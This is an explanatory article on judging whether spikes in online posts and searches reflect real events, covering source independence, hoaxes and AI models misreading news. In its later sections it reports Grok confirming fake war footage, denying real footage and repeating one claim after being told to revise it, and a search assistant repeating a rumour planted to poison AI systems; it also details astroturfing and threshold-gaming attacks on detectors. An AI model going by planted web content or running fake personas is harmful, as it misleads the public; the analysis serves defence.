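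The last filter's positive predictive value was 74%, so about a quarter of the tweets it accepted were not about an infection. Suppose it accepts 74 real infection tweets and 26 others in a normal week. If a news story multiplies the others by ten and the filter makes errors at the same rate, it will accept 334 tweets, more than three times as many, with no change in illness. The actual system did much better, perhaps because tweets about news stories are easy to recognise. But during a flu scare, someone with a cold may well post "I have the flu", and no filter of this kind can correct a sincere mistake.

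### Scoring search terms for deceptiveness

Searches are harder to filter in this way, because a query such as "flu" reveals little about why someone typed it. Priedhorsky, Osthus and colleagues instead propose scoring each search term by its deceptiveness, the share of its volume that doesn't come from illness:

g = (|δ| + |ε|) / (|u| + |δ| + |ε|)

If a term gets 1,000 searches in a week, of which illness causes 300, news causes 600 and random variation accounts for 100, its deceptiveness that week is 0.7, the share of searches not caused by illness. The term's overall score is its highest weekly deceptiveness, because a term that is reliable in most weeks can still badly distort an estimate in one.

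Deceptiveness differs from error. Basketball searches might give accurate flu estimates for years, but their deceptiveness would be close to 1 the whole time, and the estimates would fail if the basketball season moved. Nobody can observe deceptiveness directly, because that would require knowing the reason for every search.

The 2019 study by Priedhorsky, Daughton and colleagues tested whether a search term's distance from "Influenza" in Wikipedia's category system could substitute for a direct measure of its deceptiveness. Their model gave less weight to more distant terms. They fitted it to up to three flu seasons and tested it on the next two, using both real searches and artificial data with known deceptiveness.

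Good information about deceptiveness made the model's errors smaller, but it hardly helped the model predict whether flu would rise or fall each week. The benefit was smaller for real searches than for artificial data. Weighting deceptiveness too heavily sometimes made the estimates worse than ignoring it.

Excluding search terms unrelated to "Influenza" is a sensible way to remove queries about basketball, but it does little to remove those prompted by worry, because worried people search more for the most closely related terms. Five queries about contagion, including "how long are you contagious", fitted the first three flu seasons well but greatly overestimated the peaks of the next two. Even searches for "flu" can rise before the illness does, perhaps because of publicity for vaccination.

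A coincidental term can also be useful for a while. One model that Lampos and colleagues tested had half the error of Elastic Net over eight weeks of the 2012–13 flu season. The group of queries with the most influence on it, at 62%, was about "nba injury report", which is a good indicator of winter. Those queries would probably have been useless in a summer outbreak like the one in 2009.

### Correcting against official data

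A system can also learn from its mistakes as official figures arrive. Flu Trends didn't use the CDC's recent reports in its weekly estimates, although they were available. *The Parable of Google Flu* compares the average errors, in percentage points of doctor visits:

| Data used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Earlier CDC figures and the time of year | 0.311 |
| Both, plus Flu Trends' recent errors | 0.232 |

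Old official data gave better estimates of current flu levels than current searches did, but combining the two worked better than using either alone. The searches therefore contained useful information that Google's model, Flu Trends, was using badly. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (Preis and Moat, 2014) also found that adding Flu Trends to past flu levels reduced the error on new data by 16% to 53%.

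The comparison is slightly unfair to Flu Trends. The CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports come in, and Kandula and Shaman (2019) point out in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* that most earlier studies used the final versions, which nobody had at the time. They repeated the analysis with the figures first published and corrected Flu Trends using the previous three weeks of data. The correction reduced its mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and made its estimates more accurate than the CDC's first figures.

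ARGO, a model that Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and Samuel Kou published in 2015, includes this correction. It estimates flu levels as a weighted sum of past official levels and current search volumes. *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, which applies the method to eight Latin American countries, describes recalculating the weights every week from the latest two years of data. A penalty on large weights keeps the model from relying on too many terms. If a search term rises without a matching rise in illness, its weight falls over the following weeks.

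The method has done well in retrospective tests that used only data from before each estimate. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States* found that a state-level version that also used electronic health records outperformed Flu Trends and a model based only on past CDC figures. Ning, Yang and Kou (2019), in *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data*, report 30% less error for US regions from 2009 to 2018 than the best alternative they tested.

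ARGO is best at correcting for lasting changes, such as a new search suggestion. It can't detect a sudden scare until official data arrive, and even then that week is only one of the 104 that determine the model's weights. It also uses past flu levels, which limits the error. If searches alone imply a level of 4%, last week's official figure was 2%, and the model weights them equally, it will estimate 3%. But the same averaging would make it underestimate a real outbreak that doubled in a week.

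Regular correction also needs an official series to correct against. Flu has one every week, but explosions at a particular chemical plant don't.

### When an alert creates its own chatter

A system that publishes its findings can change what it measures. When Google Flu Trends launched in 2008, the *New York Times* printed one of the search queries in its model. Copeland and colleagues report that searches for it increased immediately, which is one reason Google kept the other queries secret.

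Flu Trends' estimates also became news. *Algorithmic futures* (Duclos, 2019) describes how record figures in early 2013 led to headlines such as "Is It Time to Panic?". Readers who then searched for flu would have raised the next estimate, which could lead to more headlines. Nobody knows how many searches the headlines caused, so this loop may explain a little or a lot of the overestimate.

The effect depends on how strongly people react. Suppose each percentage point of overestimate causes enough searches to add half a point to the next estimate. If the original cause persists, an initial error of one point then grows toward two points (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …). If each point added 0.9, the total would approach ten. If each point added one or more, the error would keep growing until people lost interest.

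Keeping the queries secret doesn't prevent this feedback loop, because people can react to the headline without knowing the queries. Secrecy also makes errors harder for outsiders to find, as Lazer and colleagues complained. Sending alerts privately to experts, as epitweetr did, largely avoids the loop, but that isn't an option for warnings meant for the public.

A system that issues public warnings can record when each one went out and give less weight to chatter that follows it. It can also discard posts that link to the warning or repeat its wording. This is easier for LastQuake, whose first rush of users comes before any notification, than for Flu Trends, which published new estimates throughout the season. By January 2013 almost any search for flu could have been partly a response to an earlier estimate.

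## How many independent reports stand behind a spike?

An operator who doubts an alert will often look for a second source. That source helps more if it learned of the event independently than if it copied the first one.

Suppose an event happens in 1 of every 1,000 hours. Source A reports 90% of such events and raises a false alarm in 1% of other hours, so its alert has a likelihood ratio of 90 and raises the probability of an event to 8.3%. Source B is just as accurate and also raises an alert. If B works independently, its alert also has a likelihood ratio of 90, and the odds rise from 90:999 to 8,100:999, a probability of 89%. If B repeats whatever A reports, B was certain to raise an alert after A did, whether or not there was an event, so the likelihood ratio of its alert is 1 and the probability stays at 8.3%.

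Often the operator doesn't know which kind of source B is. Say that B copies A with probability c and otherwise looks for itself. Once A has raised an alert, there are two cases:

- If the event happened, B raises an alert with probability c + 0.9(1 − c).
- If it didn't, B raises an alert with probability c + 0.01(1 − c).

B's likelihood ratio is therefore

(c + 0.9(1 − c)) / (c + 0.01(1 − c))

At c = 0.5 this is 0.95/0.505, or about 1.9.

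| Chance that B copies A | B's likelihood ratio | Probability of an event after both alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 89% |
| 1% | 45 | 80% |
| 10% | 8.3 | 43% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 14% |
| 100% | 1 | 8.3% |

In 100,000 hours, A raises 90 true alerts and 999 false ones. An independent B would agree with only about 10 of the false ones, but a B that copies A half the time would agree with about 505. Because independent sources rarely make the same mistake, even a B that copies 1% of the time agrees with A's false alarms twice as often as an independent source would, which halves B's likelihood ratio.

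The formula assumes that B copies true and false reports equally often, without checking them. If B copied 60% of false reports and only 40% of true ones, the ratio would be about 1.6. The formula also assumes that when B doesn't copy, nothing misleads both sources at once. This assumption can easily fail. For example, the people who reported drones over New Jersey didn't have to copy one another, because the same news coverage had prompted all of them to look up.

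Adding more sources helps much less if they all copy together. Suppose ten more sources raise alerts, and each copies A with probability 0.5. If each decides separately, the ratios multiply and the probability of an event reaches 98%. But if all ten use the same news agency, they may copy together or not at all. They would then all repeat a false alarm at least half the time, so the ratio for the whole group can't exceed 2, and the probability stays below 16%, even with a thousand sources.

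### Copying in news about bird flu

Researchers can measure some copying by following citations. Valentin, Boudoua and colleagues (2023), in *Dissemination of information in event-based surveillance, a case study of Avian Influenza*, did this for outbreaks in birds between July 2018 and June 2019. They took 337 English-language news reports from PADI-web, an automatic tool that searches the news for animal diseases, and 115 from HealthMap. For each outbreak in a report, they traced the chain of sources from the one the report cited back to the origin.

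National and local veterinary authorities made up 80% of the original sources. Most reports passed through one or two intermediaries, often news sites, before reaching the tools. Of the 287 sources in the combined network, only 69 cited more than one other source during the year. A news site could cite different sources for different outbreaks, so relying on one source for any single outbreak was probably even more common. The method can't detect copying without credit.

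A single origin is fine if it is reliable. Veterinary authorities mostly announce outbreaks that a laboratory has verified, so one announcement is strong evidence, and twenty articles repeating it don't make that evidence any stronger.

By the study's counts, the two tools detected 261 events in total, and only 37 appeared in both. Countries reported 351 outbreaks to the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) that year. PADI-web found 199 of them (57%), HealthMap found 60 (17%), and both found 33. That overlap is close to the 34 expected if the tools found outbreaks independently, so combining them clearly improves coverage. But their false reports could still be related, because both tools could pick up an outbreak that a veterinary authority announced by mistake.

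### Duplicates in event databases

A database can also record copies of one story as separate events. GDELT (Global Data on Events, Language and Tone) and ICEWS (the International Crisis Early Warning System) are large databases built by software that goes through news articles sentence by sentence and records who did what to whom. Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016), in *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events*, checked how many of the two databases' protest records referred to real protests.

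GDELT had 431,549 protest records up to July 2014, and 344,481 of them had a working web link. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates and records that failed keyword and date checks, which left 113,932. A program classified just under half of those as being about actual protests, and people who read 1,000 records found roughly the same share. The researchers conclude that only 21% of the working links led to a true protest event. The article's counts give about 16%, so the 21% may be a share of another total.

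ICEWS did better than GDELT. After a keyword filter, about 80% of its records were about protests, and fewer than 20% were duplicates. Neither system was designed to remove duplicates, and users have sometimes treated repeated records as a sign that an event is important. Repeated records are a reasonable measure of attention, but they make one widely covered protest look like several. GDELT also kept adding news sources, so its counts could rise even if the number of protests did not.

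Wang and colleagues also compared both databases with a list of Latin American protests compiled by MITRE's analysts, who used the same kind of list to score EMBERS. The correlations with the list were only 0.22 for GDELT and 0.23 for ICEWS, and the correlation between the two databases was 0.32. They matched better during large surges, such as the one in Venezuela in January 2014. These figures are ten years old, and the software may have improved. But two databases that draw on the same news may agree because they processed the same article, so their agreement doesn't amount to two independent reports.

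### Tracing a report to its source

A better measure than the number of posts is the number of separate origins. Finding them can be difficult even for a famous case. On 7 April 2025, US share prices jumped on a false headline that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in his new tariffs. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*, reconstructed its path for the fact-checking site PolitiFact:

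| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:30 | A Fox News presenter asks Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, about a 90-day pause. Hassett replies that the president will decide. |
| 10:09 | Share prices start to rise. Two X accounts later say that the headline was already circulating. |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with nearly 700 followers, posts the claim and attributes it to Hassett. |
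| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an X account with 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, posts it. |
| About 10:14 | Presenters on the business channel CNBC repeat it while trying to explain the rise in prices. |
| Soon after | Reuters publishes a story that cites CNBC. |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House has called the claim "fake news". |

Michigan Public (2025) adds that dozens of other verified accounts shared the claim before the news organisations did. By 10:20, a system might have counted those accounts, a television channel, a news agency and a rising stock market as separate confirmations. They all seem to go back to one headline whose author is unknown.

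The rise in prices was especially misleading because traders were probably reacting to the headline itself. The people behind the Walter Bloomberg account told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had seen another account's post and judged the headline credible because the market was moving.

An analyst can trace a report like this by starting with the earliest version, as Reuters Tracer did automatically for tweets. But the earliest public post isn't always the origin. A search of X would have led to a post by Hammer Capital, made two minutes after prices began to rise. The account later said it had only repeated what trading desks were sending around. People can also delete the original post, or start a rumour in a private chat that no monitoring system can read.

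The analyst then has to separate eyewitnesses from people who are repeating the report. An eyewitness can usually give a place and a time, and will often mention something that earlier posts don't. First-person wording isn't enough to identify one, since the joke about Klay Thompson's bricks used it too. Checking the tariff headline didn't require an eyewitness, because Hassett had supposedly said it on television and anyone could have watched the recording and found that he hadn't.

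Comparing the wording of reports can reveal copying, and shared mistakes are the best clue. Daily Dot pointed out that CNBC's on-screen text matched the X post, which said the pause would apply to "all countries except China". Hassett hadn't mentioned China in his answer. Two people who had each watched the interview would be very unlikely to add the same exception by chance. Shared correct details are weaker evidence of copying, because people who feel an earthquake may all write "earthquake" independently. Photographs of a fire suggest separate photographers if they were taken from different angles, but not if they are the same picture with different captions. If a copy of the photograph predates the supposed fire, it is evidence of some other event.

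On 9 April Trump did announce a 90-day pause for all countries except China. Nobody has found the headline's author, so they may have heard about the plan, but Hassett hadn't said what the headline attributed to him. Anyone who later scored the headline only on whether a pause followed would count a false report as an early warning.

### When silence is evidence

The last check is to look for reports that should exist if the claim is true. The likelihood ratio for a source's silence is the chance that the source misses a real event divided by the chance that it stays silent when there is no event. If A raises an alert and B doesn't, the ratio for B's silence is 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1, and the probability of an event falls from 8.3% to 0.9%.

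This result doesn't depend on how often B copies, as long as it doesn't always copy. If B had copied A, it would have raised an alert, so its silence means it looked for itself and found nothing. A frequent copier's silence can therefore be strong evidence, provided it had the chance to see A's report.

Silence from a source that misses many events is much weaker evidence that nothing happened. Suppose an analyst thinks a bird flu outbreak is 50% likely, and suppose PADI-web and HealthMap rarely report outbreaks that didn't happen. Given the sensitivities Valentin and colleagues measured, silence from PADI-web would lower the probability to about 30%, while silence from HealthMap would lower it only to 45%.

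The lack of other reports was much more informative on 23 April 2013, when hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a US news agency. At 1:07 p.m. they posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reports that the tweet had about 4,000 retweets when Twitter suspended the account 15 minutes later. The Dow Jones share index fell by about 143 points, or 1%, and quickly recovered, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* reports that the larger S&P 500 index briefly lost $136.5 billion, but that the role of automated trading is hard to establish.

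The retweets added no evidence beyond the original tweet. Although AP is normally a very reliable source, a hacked account was a likelier explanation than a real explosion unless other reports appeared. Hackers had taken over two CBS accounts that week, and explosions that injure a president in the White House are extremely rare.

DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* (2013) notes that the tweet never appeared on AP's own news wire, which other news organisations use for their reporting. Journalists were also gathering at the White House for the daily briefing and would have noticed explosions. One of them, AP's Julie Pace, told the others that the account had been hacked, according to The Washington Times (2013).

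A source's silence is strong evidence against an event only if the source would have known about it and reported it by now, and the system would have seen the report. Reporters inside the White House meet these conditions within minutes of an event there. But many sources can go silent for the same reason. An earthquake may cut off electricity and phone networks, so the worst-hit town may post nothing while its neighbours post a great deal.

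Official bodies may have good reasons to delay an announcement, such as waiting for a laboratory result. PADI-web detected 47 outbreaks before countries notified WOAH, one of them 112 days before, and HealthMap detected 26 before notification. A system that treated the lack of a notification as proof that nothing had happened would have rejected all these detections, and one that waited for the notification would have had no lead time. Valentin and colleagues instead suggest sending alerts when an article doesn't mention WOAH, since a local authority may have announced an outbreak that WOAH doesn't yet know about.

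People can also think online chatter has dropped when it hasn't, if they don't compare it with a baseline. In October 2026, viral posts claimed that strikes on the data centres of Yandex, a Russian technology company, had silenced Russian bots. *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, by the online network analysis firm Graphika, found no notable decline in activity.

### One author, many voices

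A hoaxer can fabricate the reports that an investigator would look for. In a hoax on 11 September 2014, people in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, received text messages warning of toxic fumes from an explosion at the Columbian Chemicals plant. According to PBS News Hour, they could also find online a video of the explosion, another in which the militant group Islamic State claimed responsibility, and screenshots that seemed to come from CNN and a local television station. The journalist Adrian Chen told WUWM (2015) that dozens of accounts posing as ordinary Americans also sent hundreds of tweets.

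There had been no explosion. Chen traced the hoax to the Internet Research Agency, an organisation in St Petersburg that paid people to post propaganda under false names. The same group had also tried to spread false news of an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta.

An investigator would normally treat a text message, a video and a television station's web page as more independent than three copies of one tweet, because different people usually produce them. In this case one organisation produced all three. In the copying formula, c was 1, and there was no honest source A to copy. But the hoaxers couldn't control the plant, and *Russian 'Internet Trolls' Behind Louisiana Chemical Explosion Hoax* reports that Columbian Chemicals issued a statement saying there had been no incident.

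If one group can produce any number of posts, volume can't rule out a hoax. Suppose a real explosion at a plant happens once in 100,000 hours, a hoax about one happens once in a million hours, and nothing else would cause such a spike in posts. If both produce equally convincing posts, the probability that a spike reflects a real explosion is 91%, or 50% if hoaxes are as common as explosions. A spike ten times as large wouldn't change either figure if the hoaxers could easily produce it.

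Hoaxers who know a system's threshold can also deliberately trigger it. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019) describes how they got false topics onto Twitter's list of trends in Turkey. An operator made many accounts each post the same keyword once, in a short burst, and then delete the posts. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) found that the accounts usually posted within a minute and deleted their tweets before the keyword reached the list. Real users then saw the trend and joined in, so anyone who investigated later would have found mostly sincere posts.

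Such an attack doesn't need many accounts. After a quiet hour, just over ten tweets in a minute would have triggered the Geological Survey's earthquake detector at its moderate setting. Raising the threshold forces an attacker to use more accounts, but it also makes the detector miss more real events. Requiring evidence that is harder to fake, such as the seismic data that EMSC uses, is a better defence where it exists.

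An attacker could also use fake posts to hide a real event. The topic that normally gets 20 independent posts an hour has an alert at 34. If fake accounts add 20 posts an hour for a week, a counter that uses the past week as its baseline will raise its threshold to 59. If the fake posts then stop and a real event doubles the genuine posts to 40 an hour, the higher threshold cuts the counter's chance of catching the event in the first hour from 85% to about 0.3%.

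### AI-run personas

Running hundreds of believable fake accounts used to require many people. Workers at the Internet Research Agency told Chen that they worked 12-hour shifts and had to post hundreds of comments under different names. AI agents can now do much of this work.

The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents…* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation into groups in China, Iran and Israel that used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts. US officials told the newspaper that the agents handled every stage of a campaign, from opening the accounts to coordinating their messages. The Israeli company IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts, about 1,000 of which worked. Its co-founder said the agents had little success getting people to engage with posts, and that the project was defensive research, not an influence campaign.

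These accounts may be hard to recognise as copies of one another. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, explain that programs usually detect coordinated accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be independent, such as posting the same text at the same time. AI agents can give each account its own slang, posting times and history, so comparing the accounts' wording may not show that they are connected. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) adds that each message can look genuine on its own, and the coordination may be visible only in the overall pattern of posts. Even that pattern is ambiguous, because real crowds also post in bursts when something happens.

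A hundred differently worded posts are therefore weaker evidence of a hundred witnesses than they were a few years ago. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms continuously look for unusual coordination, but they expect attackers to respond by imitating genuine crowds. They think no detector will catch every attack, so the realistic aim is to make attacks more expensive and easier to discover.

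Some operations have invented authorities instead of crowds. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used seven invented Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). A program that counted bylines could have treated the journalists as seven independent sources.

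OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had described a similar case in August. Accounts from Russia had used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of 36 articles sampled from the experts' profiles were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it by other people. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026) adds that the institute listed real experts without their consent, including some of the council's own. Asking one of them would have exposed the deception, but a program that checked only whether the experts existed would have missed it.

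There is little evidence so far that such operations persuade many people. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that a network of probably fake accounts had invented a breach of ChatGPT users' data. Most of the posts got little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI found no sign that genuine accounts with a wide reach had spread the claim. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but questions whether they change public opinion. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which is about Africa, argues that effective campaigns still depend on local networks of people, so operations that combine humans and AI will probably be more common than fully automatic ones.

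But a campaign can mislead a monitoring system without persuading anyone. Posts that no human reads still add to the count, and a thousand accounts with no followers could push a topic that normally gets 20 posts an hour far above its threshold. Giving more weight to well-known accounts would reduce this risk, but it would also give less weight to an ordinary resident with 50 followers who is the first to see a real fire.

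## What changes when a language model reads the posts?

Over the US Labor Day weekend in 2025, the hashtags #trumpisdead and #whereistrump trended on X. Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe (2025) report in PolitiFact that millions of people made or watched TikTok videos speculating that President Trump had died or had a medical emergency such as a stroke. He was alive, and photographers saw him leave the White House to play golf.

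A system that only counts posts would have raised an alert even with a higher threshold, because the spike was so large. Reading the posts would have helped more. Users shared part of a quote from Vice President JD Vance, and influencers pointed to Trump's lack of public events and demanded answers from the White House. People who post such things suspect that something has happened, but they aren't reporting a death they witnessed or heard about from a witness. A language model can check the posts behind every alert for this difference.

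### What reading adds to a count

A language model that reads the posts helps most with false alarms caused by jokes, songs and figures of speech. Older programs that score posts as positive or negative handle these badly. *Contextualized Early Detection of Online Firestorms* (Shala, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) cites case studies in which such programs were right only 74% of the time, and got positive sentiment wrong more than 90% of the time in very sarcastic discussions. A language model can use the rest of the conversation to interpret a post, such as talk of the game that prompted the posts about Klay Thompson's bricks.

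In the earlier example of a rare event, 8.3% of the system's alerts were true. Suppose a language model reads the posts behind each alert and passes on 95% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones. That step has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 and raises the share of true alerts to 46%. Because the model also discards one true alert in 20, the system's sensitivity falls from 90% to about 86%.

The 10% is the least reliable figure here, because a model might discard nearly all the false alarms caused by song titles but hardly any of those caused by a well-written hoax.

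A model can also merge reports in different languages. The Geological Survey's earthquake detector needed a list of words such as "terremoto" and "gempa", but a model can match a Turkish post and an English one about the same fire without one. ECDC's *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026) describes Epi+, a multilingual platform for event-based surveillance that nine pilot countries will start using in 2027. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield recalls that a chatbot found a Turkish source, the only one that had debunked a conspiracy theory.

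The language of a question can also change the answer. In a *Nature* study cited by NPR, models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. The pattern was similar for other countries with little media freedom. This complicates event detection, because the first witnesses to an accident usually post in the local language, as does the censored local press.

Place and time are harder to identify. Epitweetr identified the right country for only 30% of a sample of tweets, and EMBERS couldn't recognize "#1Dmx" as a date. Language models should do much better on both, since they can use clues from the whole text. But *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) found that models extracting outbreak data did well on dates and case counts but were less consistent on specific locations. A wrong location can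 matter more than a wrong case count, because it can send the alert to the wrong health department.

The largest difference is probably that a model with access to search can look for more evidence, while a system that only counts posts depends on more posts arriving. The model can trace a claim to its source within minutes, and can do this for every alert. But it can also mistake copies of the original rumour for independent confirmation.

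### Outbreak reports and online firestorms

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tried language models on outbreak information. *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) reports that, in exploratory research, AI helped bring together scattered information on outbreaks faster than a manual review. It adds that such tools still need human oversight before anyone uses them in real surveillance. The speed is useful, but it doesn't show that the summaries are accurate, and they save little time if an epidemiologist has to check every line.

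An earlier system from the same centre started from text that WHO had already checked. It used several language models to extract facts from WHO's Disease Outbreak News into a dataset that is updated daily (Consoli, Coletti and colleagues, 2025, *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph*). Using several models can remove some random mistakes, but not those the models share because they learned from much the same text.

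*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis* includes the instructions its models received for writing outbreak reports. The models had to tie every descriptive claim to the records supplied and point out what was missing, so a reader can trace each of these claims to a record. In all this work, the models start from documents about outbreaks, so the hardest step, deciding whether a burst of posts reflects an outbreak, happens before they start.

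Shala and colleagues tested a model on something closer to a live stream. An online firestorm is a sudden wave of angry posts about a person or an organisation, and their system tries to recognise one while a Reddit thread is still growing:

1. After the first five comments, a language model reads the thread and estimates the share of negative comments, how far people are piling on, and how many users are adding to the conflict. It also judges whether a firestorm is emerging or under way.
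2. If all three estimates reach fixed thresholds and the model sees at least an emerging firestorm, the system issues a warning.
3. Otherwise it waits for five more comments and reads the thread again from the start, up to 100 comments.

The researchers tried 125 combinations of thresholds on 80 threads, half of them firestorms, and kept the one with the highest score. The score was twice the sensitivity, minus the false alarm rate and a small penalty for late warnings. They report high sensitivity, with warnings after only a few comments.

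The test was probably too easy. The full dataset has 100 firestorms and 100 calm threads, and 85 of the calm threads but none of the firestorms come from science communities such as r/askscience. A rule that labelled every thread outside those communities a firestorm would catch all 100 firestorms and classify 92.5% of all threads correctly, without using the text of any comment. Only three of the calm threads are about politics, so the test barely measures whether the system can tell a firestorm from an ordinary political argument.

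The scoring rule also depends on firestorms being common. It allows the false-alarm rate to rise by up to two percentage points for each point gained in sensitivity. When half of the threads are firestorms, that means up to two more false alarms for each extra firestorm caught. If one thread in 1,000 were a firestorm, the limit would be about 2,000 false alarms.

Repeated reading causes a smaller problem. The researchers set the thresholds with one reading every ten comments, but the finished system reads each thread every five, so it has up to 20 chances to raise a false alarm instead of ten. If each reading had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance per thread would rise from about 10% to 18%. The real increase would be smaller, because successive readings share most of their comments.

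An online firestorm consists of posts, so a system that detects one has shown only that people are angry, and a false rumour about a company can make them as angry as a true one.

### False events

Grok had already produced a false headline before the one about Thompson. On 4 April 2024, the day X began rolling out a new version of its Explore page, the page showed Grok's headline "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles". Iran had not attacked. Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024) reported that many paying X users had posted the same copied claim, alongside an unverified video of explosions. X's software apparently treated the surge in posts as a story, and Grok wrote it up as fact. Twitter had employed human editors to explain trends, but Musk laid them off in 2022.

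An Iranian attack was plausible that week because Israel had just bombed Iran's embassy in Syria, and Iran did fire missiles and drones at Israel nine days later. But tension also makes false reports more common, because people are more likely to invent and share a claim that others will believe. A model that raises its estimate of the chance of an attack because of the news should also raise its estimate of the chance of false rumours about one.

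Grok could also give different answers to the same question. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined the first days of the war in June 2025. One AI-generated video, which supposedly showed a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv, got more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Grok both confirmed and denied that strikes had damaged the airport, sometimes within the same minute. Other replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

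Before a community note (a correction written by X users) appeared under the video, 31% of Grok's replies said Tel Aviv's airport had been damaged. Afterwards, Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although some of its replies still called the video real. Much of the improvement therefore came from people who had checked the video.

Asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer would help if the errors were random. With a 31% chance of error each time, the majority of five independent answers would be wrong about 18% of the time. It wouldn't help with an error that the model repeats. Some questions also get consistent answers. DFRLab examined more than 170 replies about a claim that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent who was safe in Israel, and Grok consistently answered that it couldn't verify this.

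In another case DFRLab describes, Grok judged a fake video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv to be real because of accurate news reports of strikes. The reports were good evidence that missiles had hit Israel but poor evidence that the video was real, since people also make fakes about real attacks.

RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* found the same mistake in March 2026. A user posted footage of a fire at Glasgow's Central Station and claimed it showed Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. Grok agreed, calling the scene "consistent with reports" of missile debris. Almost any burning building would have been consistent with those reports. It would have been more useful to look for details that could distinguish Glasgow from Tel Aviv, such as the shape of the station. Grok later changed the date of the fire to 2024 but still said it was in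 Tel Aviv.

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's search assistant falsely told users that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June and that Vance had died of it too. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* links the claim to r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members publish false stories to see whether AI systems will repeat them. Members made up this story, and a site called WKNA49 then published it as if it were a news report. DuckDuckGo's assistant cited that article together with an unrelated ABC News report.

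Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* calls WKNA49 an official news channel, while the blog post *When the Internet Lies to AI* calls it a fake local news website. The second description fits the article better. The claim had one origin regardless of who runs the site, and the ABC link added a trusted name but no evidence.

DuckDuckGo said that the assistant had been "deliberately tricked", and fixed the result. That is true, but a system that reads the open web has to expect people to try to trick it. The story was also easy to check. If a US president had died on 7 June, every major news organisation would have been covering it for more than two weeks by the time journalists wrote about the error. The assistant apparently didn't treat the lack of such coverage as evidence against the story.

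Its design may have made this harder. According to DuckDuckGo, the assistant's answers always link to one or two sources, so there is little to compare. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) lists the models behind the company's AI tools, and most are small and cheap, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.4 nano.

### Real events that models deny

A model can also reject a true report. In March 2026, after Israeli strikes on Tehran, a real video showed fire running along drainage canals beside a city street. Grok told users it showed a 2017 wildfire in Los Angeles. RTÉ reports that people added community notes and posted footage of the 2017 fire for comparison, and that X's head of product told Grok to revise its answer, but Grok repeated the claim. One reason it gave was that there were no verified reports of the exact scene. That is weak evidence, because a fire on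 one street may go unreported when a city is under attack.

Grok also said that footage from Minab, where a strike on a girls' school killed at least 160 people, showed the aftermath of a 2021 attack in Kabul. At the time, some X users were claiming that the strike hadn't happened. In the summer of 2025, Grok had told users that two photographs of hungry children in Gaza came from Syria and Yemen. A French lawmaker who had shared one of them was then publicly accused of spreading disinformation.

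It is reasonable to be suspicious of war footage, since X was full of old clips and AI-generated videos that week. If 80% of such videos are fake, a model should start with an 80% estimate that any given one is fake. But the side-by-side comparison with the 2017 fire should have changed that estimate substantially, and it apparently had no effect.

Events after a model's training cause a similar problem. Consoli, Bertolini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Health Perspectives*, list slow knowledge updates among the limits of generative AI in public health. After a gunman tried to kill Trump in July 2024, Meta's chatbot sometimes denied that the attack had happened. Cercone and Swann (2024) report that some users accused Meta of hiding information and that the company said it was working on the problem.

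Searching the web doesn't always correct a model's outdated knowledge. In 2025, media organisations from 18 countries checked 3,000 answers from four AI assistants, according to DW. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Francis as the current pope after Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot did so even in an answer that gave the correct date of Francis's death.

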